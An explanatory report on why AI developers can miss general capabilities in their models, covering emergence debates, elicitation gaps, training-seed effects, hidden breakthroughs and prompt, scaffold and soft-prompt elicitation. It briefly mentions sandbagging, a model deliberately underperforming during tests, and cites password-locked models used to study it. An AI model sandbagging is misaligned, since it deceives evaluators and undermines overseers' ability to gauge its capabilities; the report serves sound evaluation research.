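# Detecting general capabilities that emerge unnoticed during AI development

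## How an AI system can have abilities its developers do not know about

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write software, translate, solve mathematical problems and operate other programs. Developers train a model on very large amounts of data rather than programming each ability, then find out through tests and ordinary use what it has learned to do. No set of tests covers everything, so a model can have an ability for weeks or years before anyone recognises it. The ability may be a narrow skill, but the more consequential cases involve a general capability, meaning one that raises performance across many different tasks, such as reasoning, planning or long independent work.

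### How developers make a model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development as a series of stages that often overlap. The longest is usually pre-training, in which a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Language models are trained at this stage to predict the next word. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Along the way, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a fault or compare the model with earlier versions.

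In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the right answer to a mathematical problem. They typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then build a scaffold around the model, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Many companies use the model internally before releasing it, or instead of releasing it, and Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. Developers continue to update the model after release, and its abilities accumulate from one training round to the next, so there is no point at which the model is complete and someone could write down a fixed list of its abilities.

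Nobody could write the list before training either. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explains why in a guide to emergent abilities. A neural network begins as a mathematical function full of random numbers, which a training algorithm adjusts to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Programmers specify the algorithm, but nobody enters the fact that apples grow on trees or the rule that "bring" needs an object. Training produces billions or trillions of numbers that still look random, and their combined abilities are, in a phrase CSET adopts, "discovered, not designed". The text that a model learns to predict includes worked proofs, program code and translated sentences, so training favours any internal processes that help to continue such text, whether or not a developer had the resulting skills in mind.

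Developers can forecast a model's average success at predicting text, which improves smoothly as they add data and computing power. Performance on individual tasks changes less smoothly, and developers cannot tell from a forecast of the average which tasks a model will become able to do. CSET distinguishes two meanings of "emergence" that people often confuse. In the broad sense, every ability of a neural network is emergent, because nobody designed it in. In the narrow sense, an ability is emergent only if it appears abruptly and smaller models gave no reason to expect it. An ability that appears gradually can also easily go unnoticed.

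### What counts as a capability

A capability is something a model can do when used in some feasible way, even if it does not do so by default. A latent capability is one that has not appeared under the prompts or tests people have used so far.

Stricter definitions exist. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, counts a capability as present when

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

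Here M is the model, q a question, p a prompt, m the score and τ a baseline. E is the average over a range of questions and prompts, and the result must also hold under small changes of wording. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. The average depends heavily on the choice of prompts. A model that solves a problem only under one unusual prompt in a thousand will average close to zero, yet a user who knows that prompt can get the solution every time. For detection, it is therefore safer to use the more generous definition, which counts a capability as present if prompting or steering can bring it out at all.

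Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance through prompts (asking it to reason step by step, for example), tools, more computing time or further training. In its example guidelines, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, aims for a score that reflects what a model could do with a plausible amount of later enhancement, rather than what it can do as it stands. A companion report from METR (2024) recommends adding a safety margin, since the developer may improve its methods before the next round of tests, and outsiders may steal the model and improve it themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

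The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model achieves with better elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of exploiting one common type of software flaw, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model reached 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several, a gap of 95 percentage points without any retraining. Barnett and Thiergart chose this example to make a point, so it is a poor guide to the usual size of such gaps.

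A capability overhang is the total of the abilities in existing models that nobody has yet found or used. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used the term this way when GPT-4 came out, in a remark recorded on Willison's blog (2023). He thought neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do. The term has since acquired a second meaning. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses it for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people and businesses get from them. Wider adoption would close that gap, which can be large even when everyone knows about the abilities, whereas an overhang in Clark's sense closes only when somebody discovers the abilities.

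### Competence and performance

A woman who speaks Finnish and Portuguese might work in a Lisbon office where everyone speaks to her in Portuguese. Her colleagues could sit beside her for ten years and misinterpret nothing they saw, yet never learn that she speaks Finnish, because she never had occasion to speak it there. Overhearing one phone call in Finnish would be enough for them to find out.

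An employee who speaks Finnish, but has never done so at the office, has a competence that her performance there has not shown. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate it in a form that fits machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, since a student who cheats performs well without competence and a nervous one may fail despite it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models mostly apply this lesson to success, which they distrust, while taking failure at face value.

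A model often fails a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. For example, Hu and Frank wanted to know whether language models track grammatical agreement. They could ask a model which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they could compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because answering the question also required the model to judge grammar explicitly. In another case, people had outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. A model may also fail because it lacks room to compute, much as a student may fail to solve a problem mentally but solve it immediately with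 pen and paper.

This reasoning could excuse any failure, so Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions for using it: the supposed obstacle must actually lower performance, and it must be conceptually separate from the ability in question. People still disagree about particular cases. When models did worse on letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also required counting, which the models were bad at. The cleanest way to settle such a dispute is to remove the obstacle and see whether the model succeeds, and hidden competence remains a hypothesis until someone does this.

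### Four ways an ability goes unnoticed

The simplest reason developers miss an ability is that no test covers it. According to CSET, researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run a trial of whether such a model helps people plan a biological attack. The trial found no significant help, but if the model had provided it, that ability would have been available to the public for almost a year before any test could reveal it. Users discover some untested abilities by accident. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the Centre for Future Generations, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a developer must put a model in front of a million people "before you discover some of the things that it can do".

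Even when a test exists, it may no longer be informative. Bengio and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when many models score close to the maximum, so that it no longer separates them well. By late 2025 the leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. A successor that reasons far better has fewer than ten points left to gain, so a developer looking only at that score would record a minor upgrade.

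Tests that are otherwise well suited to finding an ability can miss it when elicitation is poor. One of AISI's cybersecurity exercises, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because the run ended before the model could finish. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it mainly leads testers to underestimate how well a model can do long independent work, one of the general capabilities that developers most need to recognise. At a limit of 50 million tokens, a single run cost AISI only about $10 on average, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and repetitions, which raises the total cost.

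Finally, many small gains can add up without any one of them standing out. Early language models seemed unable to add three-digit numbers until they reached a certain size, when their scores jumped. CSET recounts that Stanford researchers later gave partial credit for each digit and found steady improvement all along. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all three right with probability p³, so a rise in p from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the share of correct answers from about 13% to 51%. The effect is larger in longer tasks. If 30 steps must all succeed, going from 90% to 99% reliability per step raises the chance of finishing from about 4% to 74%. In real work, a failed step doesn't always ruin the task, because a model can notice and correct some of its errors. Still, a team that tracks single steps sees a routine gain of nine percentage points,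 perhaps spread over several updates, and may never check how much that gain improves the model's performance on whole tasks.

A fifth possibility is that a model deliberately underperforms during a test, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

### Why failure proves less than success

The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of trying to prove that a model cannot lie. One lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that the model can lie, but a hundred tests without a lie show only that it did not lie in those situations.

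*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator picks a threshold success rate p₀, runs n independent trials and checks whether the successes are too few to fit a true rate of p₀ or more. A model with a true rate of p₀ would fail every trial with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ, so if there are no successes, the evaluator can rule out rates of p₀ or more when this probability is small, say below 5%. By this standard, a hundred straight failures rule out success rates above roughly 3%, while ruling out rates above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absence lacked the statistical power to support the accompanying policy claims.

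More trials would only partly fix those reports, because the calculation applies to only one way of using the model. An evaluator who ran "The Last Ones" a thousand times with 10 million tokens would have recorded a thousand failures and calculated a very tight bound on the success rate. That bound would have been correct for that budget but badly wrong about what the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has reached the best a model can do. Tests can therefore establish a minimum for a model's capability, but not a maximum.

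The asymmetry also has a logical basis, which *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) develops in a series of theorems. A system that can tell two cases apart may still give the same answer to both, but a system that cannot tell them apart can answer them differently only by luck. Different answers are therefore evidence that the system can tell the cases apart, while identical answers leave open whether it can.

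Successful results also need careful interpretation. Bengio and colleagues point out that models can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, and that some have trained on the test questions. Completing a task shows that a model can do that task, but a claim about a general capability needs success on varied tasks that are new to the model. Claims that a model lacks an ability vary in strength. If a model fails even the simple components of a task after serious attempts at elicitation, it probably cannot do the whole task, though Barnett and Thiergart object that it might pick up the missing pieces from material in its prompt. They also accept that a negative result could in principle be enough if human misuse is the only concern, provided that the evaluators are better than any attacker at eliciting the model's abilities. They do not think that current evaluations meet that condition.

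How much a late discovery matters depends on how soon rivals gain the same ability. The detection delay is the time between a model gaining an ability and its developer recognising it. The lead is the time between one developer reaching an ability and the next developer reaching it. Suppose a company's model acquires a new general capability in January and its nearest rival's model does so in September. If the company recognises the ability in March, it has six months in which it knows it is ahead. If it doesn't recognise the ability until October, its rival has already caught up, and the company never knew it was ahead. How long is the detection delay for general capabilities compared with the lead over rivals?

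## Theory and training experiments: do abilities appear suddenly, gradually or out of sight?

Developers can measure how late they recognised an ability only if they know when the model gained it. An ability has a clear start date if it appears within a short stretch of training, but if it builds up over months, developers can only identify the level at which it becomes useful. A model may also have an ability for some time before any ordinary prompt brings it out, in which case tests will give too late a date. Researchers have found examples of all three patterns, mostly in models far smaller than commercial ones.

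### The dispute over emergent abilities

The standard measure of progress in training a language model is its loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. Average loss improves smoothly enough to forecast. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which success did not improve smoothly, and called the abilities behind them emergent, in the narrow sense used in the previous section.

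Many of their examples used few-shot prompts, which give the model a few solved problems before the question. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' full list.

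The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how easily researchers can misread a model's failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later passed the test without any such change, at 540 billion parameters. Researchers can misjudge methods of eliciting abilities in the same way. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models of around 100 billion parameters, so a developer who tried the method on a small model could easily have dropped it.

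A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the scoring. They are the Stanford researchers who, as the previous section described, turned a jump in addition scores into a steady rise by giving partial credit. Their argument starts from a loss that falls smoothly as models grow, which means that the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly too. With independent errors, a task that needs L correct tokens has a success rate of about p^L, the rule behind the earlier three-digit example. For a task of 20 steps, it gives:

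| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of mistakes falls steadily while the share of completed tasks jumps, and small tests exaggerate the jump. At a per-step accuracy of 0.70, a model completes about one task in 1,250, so it has a 92% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 tasks.

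The partial-credit results came from testing GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When Schaeffer and colleagues kept the strict scoring but generated many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. The largest model was 26 times the size of the second largest, so earlier graphs had few points for distinguishing a steep slope from a jump.

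Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules. The first requires the output to match the target exactly, and the second gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. Under the second rule, a model that raises the correct option from 5% to 30% gains nothing if a wrong option stands at 35%. When they rescored the LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

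The 92% figure is only the share of reported jumps that occurred under the two rules, and Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore only the models whose outputs they could obtain. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss was improving in small models whose scores had not moved, and they had warned that exact matching could disguise gradual progress. But they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

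Later work has found jumps even with smooth scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

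The critics were right about long tasks with exact answers, which include the best-known examples, but the jump in usefulness on these tasks is still real. A program with two faulty steps out of 20 may be useless to the person who needs it. Developers get advance warning from a smooth measure only if they already have a test for the ability and think to score it that way. Drawing a smooth curve after the larger models exist is much easier than forecasting their performance from the smaller ones.

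### Chance in training

Graphs of emergent abilities usually show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the runs are repeated. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial values of the parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different models.

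Zhao and colleagues trained small models on addition with 200 seeds at each size. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40, so a model had to learn a procedure that worked on longer numbers than it had seen. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one model per size would probably have reported a sudden breakthrough. On a similar counting task with 250 seeds per size, they could pick one seed that gave an almost straight line and another that gave a sharp jump.

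The addition models also had a real threshold, but at a smaller size than a single series of runs would suggest. No model with fewer than three layers generalised to the longer problems. At three layers, a group of successful runs appeared abruptly, well below the size at which success became the usual result. A developer who relies on small pilot models could therefore miss an ability that models of that size can learn. If 30% of runs at some size acquire the ability, a single pilot has a 70% chance of lacking it, and five pilots will all lack it about one time in six.

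To rule out a scoring effect, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. The two groups remained. This is good evidence, at least for these tasks, against the view that continuous metrics always make sudden jumps look gradual.

Repeating the full training of a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team took Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random restarts for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 reached roughly that score or better.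 A version with 1.5 billion parameters did so with only 10% MMLU data. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, and in a statistical test, the probability that a single group would produce it by chance was below one in a thousand.

The Qwen2.5 result is weaker evidence about knowledge than it might seem. The models that scored near zero had not learned to give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, so they scored below chance. Such a model could still contain knowledge of law or chemistry that didn't affect its score. In the previous section's terms, the experiment shows a split in performance, but competence may have varied much less. The result still matters for detection, because a developer who ran the test once could have concluded that the model had no knowledge of the subjects tested.

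In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, a correct one based on sentence structure and a wrong one that moved the first auxiliary verb. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100% and some scored zero. Each larger model tended to follow one rule more consistently, but which rule it followed still depended on chance.

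### What changes inside a model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities arrive during a single training run. It uses Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved 154 checkpoints per run, most 1,000 training steps apart. The study covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size, each using a different seed.

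One of their four tasks was copying. The prompt contained a string of numbers and then the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. All ten runs learned this at 160 million parameters and above, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it sooner on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds. In each case the probability of the correct answer stayed very low for a long time and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Since probability is a continuous measure, strict scoring cannot explain the jump.

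To find the cause, the team looked at the models' attention heads. These are the parts of a transformer, the design behind most language models, that determine which earlier words the model draws on when it predicts the next one. The experiment had four steps:

1. Find the first checkpoint that solves the task and the checkpoint just before it.
2. Run the later checkpoint on the prompt and record where each head directs its attention.
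3. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but force one head at a time to use the later checkpoint's pattern, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Transfer the patterns of the 16 heads that made the most difference together.

The transfer restored most of the missing performance. For copying, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the matching place in the first string, and the model needed both. The earlier checkpoint already had the other necessary components, so a small missing part had delayed the whole ability.

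The experiment shows how close a model can be to an ability without any sign of it in its test results. It doesn't show that the earlier checkpoint already had the ability in a hidden form, because the transferred patterns came from a later stage of training and nobody could have supplied them before then. Without those patterns, the experiment gives no feasible way of getting the earlier model to copy.

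Baherwani and colleagues then built artificial tasks whose correct attention pattern they knew in advance. In one, each bit of the output depended on a few bits of the input. A model made almost no progress on a difficult version in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when the team biased its attention towards the right positions. Longer inputs made the right pattern harder to find, and more attention heads helped. This could explain why larger models, which have more heads, acquire such abilities earlier.

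The change appears abrupt partly because they tested one prompt at a time. Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different points in training, so a benchmark score averaged over hundreds of prompts would rise more gradually. Even a skill as basic as copying spread from one case to another over time.

### Why the overall curve stays smooth

If models learn in jumps, the average loss ought to be bumpy, and it usually isn't. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. They suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose also that the frequency with which the k-th most common quantum is needed follows a power law:

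p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

After a model has learned n quanta, its remaining avoidable loss comes from all the rarer ones it has yet to learn. Adding up their frequencies gives

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

Here L_n is the loss after n quanta, L_∞ is the lowest loss the model could reach and α is a positive constant. If each quantum takes up about the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size, and the loss falls along the kind of smooth curve developers use for forecasts.

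Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to work out whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples and the hundredth about one in 1,800. The network learned each subtask suddenly, yet the average loss declined smoothly. When the network learned the hundredth subtask, its performance on that subtask went from guessing to nearly perfect, but the average loss hardly moved. A developer who watches only the average loss has little chance of noticing this.

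Real language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as the theory expects when a prediction depends on a single skill. For most tokens it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if several skills contribute to one prediction, but the same gradual improvement would appear if the skills themselves were learned gradually. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the theory predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. Researchers still use the theory, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a forecast from it for cases where training text is scarce. Later experiments by Baherwani and colleagues give it some direct support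 by showing that the models abruptly learn to continue a numbered list, one of the quanta that Michaud and colleagues had identified in Pythia.

### Finding breakthroughs beneath a smooth curve

The tests described so far each target an ability chosen in advance. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method that can find sudden changes without a list of abilities. It divides the loss curve by example and by direction of change in the model's parameters.

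A model with nine million parameters can change in nine million independent directions, so the method starts by selecting a few. At intervals during training, it picks the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding those it has already chosen. (These are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.) It then drops directions in which the model only moves back and forth without reducing the average loss over the whole of training.

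The next step is to work out how much each direction contributed to the change in loss on each example. Between two checkpoints the contribution is approximately

g·d + ½λd²

where g is the slope of the loss in that direction, d is how far training moved the parameters along it and λ is the curvature. For example, a slope of −3, a movement of 0.1 and a curvature of 10 give −0.3 + 0.05, so the direction reduced the loss on that example by about 0.25.

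Finally, the method adds up these contributions over time to produce a separate curve for each example and direction, then groups the examples whose curves change in similar ways. If a group improves most sharply after the ordinary loss curve has levelled off, Kangaslahti and colleagues call that improvement a hidden breakthrough.

They first tried the method on a nine-million-parameter model that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, because the model learned them at different times, but the curves did not show when it learned to carry a one. In the best group from the ordinary curves, 51% of the examples involved carrying, compared with 97% in the best group from the new method. About 36% of the new method's groups showed a hidden breakthrough after the first 1,000 training steps, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.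 The 97% figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since it is the maximum over all groups and dividing the loss by direction produces more groups to choose from.

The researchers then applied it to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Some of the resulting groups had a recognisable grammatical theme, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The model improved suddenly on these groups along particular directions, while its ordinary loss on the same examples changed smoothly.

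A method like this could address the simplest reason for missing an ability, which is that nobody thought to test for it. But it is far from being a practical warning system. The calculations take a lot of computing power and require frequent checkpoints, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have used them only on small models. People also had to interpret the groups by reading examples and choosing labels. A rule for carrying digits is much easier to recognise this way than an improvement in planning, which might consist of hundreds of small changes with no obvious common theme.

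### Abilities that exist before prompts can reach them

In all these experiments, the model might have lacked the complete ability until its behaviour changed. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, showed directly that a model can have an ability before its behaviour reveals it. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, each described by numbers for colour and size. The models never saw a small blue circle, so a model could produce one only if it had learned to vary colour and size independently.

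The team tested checkpoints from five training runs in three ways. First, they used an ordinary prompt with the numbers for "small" and "blue". Second, they exaggerated the prompt by specifying a stronger blue than normal. Third, they changed the model's internal state directly by adding or subtracting the components that represented particular concepts. They evaluated the images with a separate network trained to recognise colours and sizes.

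The exaggerated prompts and the internal changes both began to work after about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. Ordinary prompts began to work at around 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others. Park and colleagues conclude that the model suddenly acquires the ability to combine the concepts, and only later learns to connect an ordinary request to that ability. They also took the component that processes the request from a finished model and put it into earlier checkpoints. These checkpoints produced the right images from about the same point in training as the other two methods.

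Success with an exaggerated prompt is stronger evidence of a latent capability than the transfer of attention patterns between Pythia checkpoints, because the prompt uses nothing from later in training. Anyone with access to the 6,000-step checkpoint could have tried it. The capability stayed hidden for at least 2,000 steps, a quarter of the training that the successful runs needed before ordinary prompts worked.

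An ability can stay hidden for much longer. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with women wearing hats as the missing combination. Ordinary prompts never produced it reliably in two million training steps. Changing the model's internal state did so from about 500,000 steps onwards, so the ability stayed hidden for the remaining three quarters of the run. A developer who tested that model only with ordinary prompts before releasing it would not have known it had this ability.

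Incomplete descriptions in the training data had a similar effect. In another experiment, the researchers removed the word "red" from half the descriptions of red triangles and then asked for blue triangles. The models produced them after about 1,000 training steps when given exaggerated prompts, but with ordinary prompts three of the five runs still failed after 2,000. Real captions and documents leave out a great deal, so this is one plausible way for a large model to acquire abilities that ordinary prompts do not elicit.

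Park and colleagues knew which ability to look for and which concepts to adjust. They acknowledge that their setting is simple, and they hypothesize that generative models in general acquire abilities suddenly and before prompts can elicit them. They also cite earlier signs of this in large models, including tasks on which language models did badly until they were asked to reason step by step.

*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) later found a different kind of hidden progress. Language-model-style networks performed poorly for a long time while useful internal features built up gradually, then suddenly mastered the entire task. These "quiet" features are preparations for an ability, whereas the image generators already had the complete ability. A developer who detects quiet features has some warning and may have time to prepare. Better prompts, changes to the internal state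 or fine-tuning may bring out a complete ability immediately, but such elicitation will not work on an ability that is only partly built.

### How far small models are a guide

The largest Pythia model in the attention experiments had 410 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as PaLM, which Google trained in 2022. Baherwani and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to larger models or more sophisticated abilities. Small experiments can show that something is possible in networks trained by these methods, but not how common it is in the largest models or how long it lasts there.

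Two of the findings probably apply to frontier models in some form. The arithmetic of multi-step tasks is the same for models of any size, although real systems can correct some of their mistakes, which makes the curve less steep. Chance should also still matter for abilities at the edge of what a model can learn. Larger models succeeded more reliably in the Pythia and addition experiments, so luck is unlikely to decide whether a frontier model can copy a string, but it might decide which of two similar models acquires a much harder skill first. If so, two developers with the same resources could reach an ability at different times for no reason that either could identify. Nobody can check this directly, because no company trains dozens of copies of its largest model with different seeds.

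The evidence is weakest for the general capabilities that matter most here. Copying, carrying and combining a colour with a size are at most components of such capabilities. How a broad ability such as planning appears would depend on how its components combine. If each one helps a little, sudden gains in the components add up to gradual improvement overall, as they do for most of the tokens that Michaud and colleagues examined. If a task requires every component, the model can't do it until it has learned the last one. With ten independent components, each present with probability 0.9, all ten are present only about 35% of the time. The same model could therefore improve gradually on a broad exam and suddenly on long projects. Most of these experiments also study models that learn from a fixed body of data. None of them covers the reinforcement learning that developers now use to improve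 reasoning and long independent work, which might produce abilities in a different pattern.

General capabilities seem most likely to improve gradually, with a late jump in usefulness, because they involve many skills. A hidden phase is a real possibility, but none of these experiments shows how long it would last in a commercial language model. Developers could measure this in their own models. Baherwani and colleagues found when each ability arrived by testing a checkpoint in the middle of the run, discarding the half that could not contain the change and repeating, which takes at most eight tests for 154 checkpoints. A company that recognises an ability late could search its saved checkpoints in the same way, using the elicitation method that revealed the ability, to find out how long it had been there.

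## Elicitation experiments: how much ability ordinary prompting leaves hidden

After training a model, a developer can look for hidden abilities with progressively stronger methods. Better prompts change only the text the model receives, scaffolds add software around the model, and fine-tuning changes its weights. Stronger methods usually bring out more ability, but they cost more and make it harder to tell whether an ability was there before the test.

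### Prompts and worked examples

A tester can try to bring out a hidden ability by rewriting the instructions, asking for step-by-step reasoning or putting a few solved problems before the question. This takes little besides the tester's time and requires no access to the model's parameters. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) counts an ability as present if a reasonable prompt can bring it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a prompt can ask a model to translate French like a professional, but if it includes a French-English dictionary, it only tests whether the model can look words up.

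Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, and details that seem irrelevant can change the result. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester's writing style may therefore lower a model's score without the tester knowing why.

Even a well-chosen prompt may bring out only part of an ability. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) examined whether chatbots ask a clarifying question when a request is vague. With ordinary prompts, no model asked one for more than 11% of vague requests, and larger models did no better. Better prompts raised the rate, so the models could ask, but the improvement soon levelled off. Prompts mainly changed how often a model asked, while reinforcement learning also improved the questions. This training did not lower the model's scores on six benchmarks of coding, mathematics, reasoning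 and general knowledge.

### Scaffolds and tools

Prompting alone is not enough for some tasks because the model has to search the web, run code or check its work. A scaffold lets it do so. Published scores rarely show how much a scaffold adds, since teams that test different models often use different scaffolds. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models using the same questions. GAIA is a set of tasks for a general assistant, many of which involve browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold let the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before using any tools.

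On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points. That excludes runs affected by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points. Some of the variation may have come from the tools, because the simplest scaffold had a web browser while the other two had a search tool. Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions than the two weaker Anthropic models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. On the easier questions, Opus did best with the simplest scaffold, so a developer could not safely choose one scaffold for all tasks.

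Larger gaps exist in other fields. Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real software problems with light elicitation and 62% with thorough elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, cites evidence from METR that elicitation method matters much more than model version on some tasks. On such tasks, a company could gain more by improving the scaffold for its current model than by waiting for the next one.

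Good scaffolds take time to build. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in one study and did less tuning for the others. Even with many tools, a scaffold can't help much if the model never tries the right approach.

### Soft prompts

Language models convert each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt supplies such lists directly, so it isn't limited to those that match real words. The tester inserts the lists into the model's input, measures the loss on the desired output and calculates how to adjust the numbers to reduce it. After many rounds, the result is the best soft prompt the search found for steering the model towards that output. The model's own parameters stay fixed throughout.

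Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses the length of the soft prompt to measure how far a model is from a behaviour:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

Here M is the model, D the set of training examples, L the loss with a soft prompt of n tokens, and T the loss that counts as success. A distance of one token means the behaviour is very easy to reach. If no prompt length works, the model may be unable to produce the behaviour from any input.

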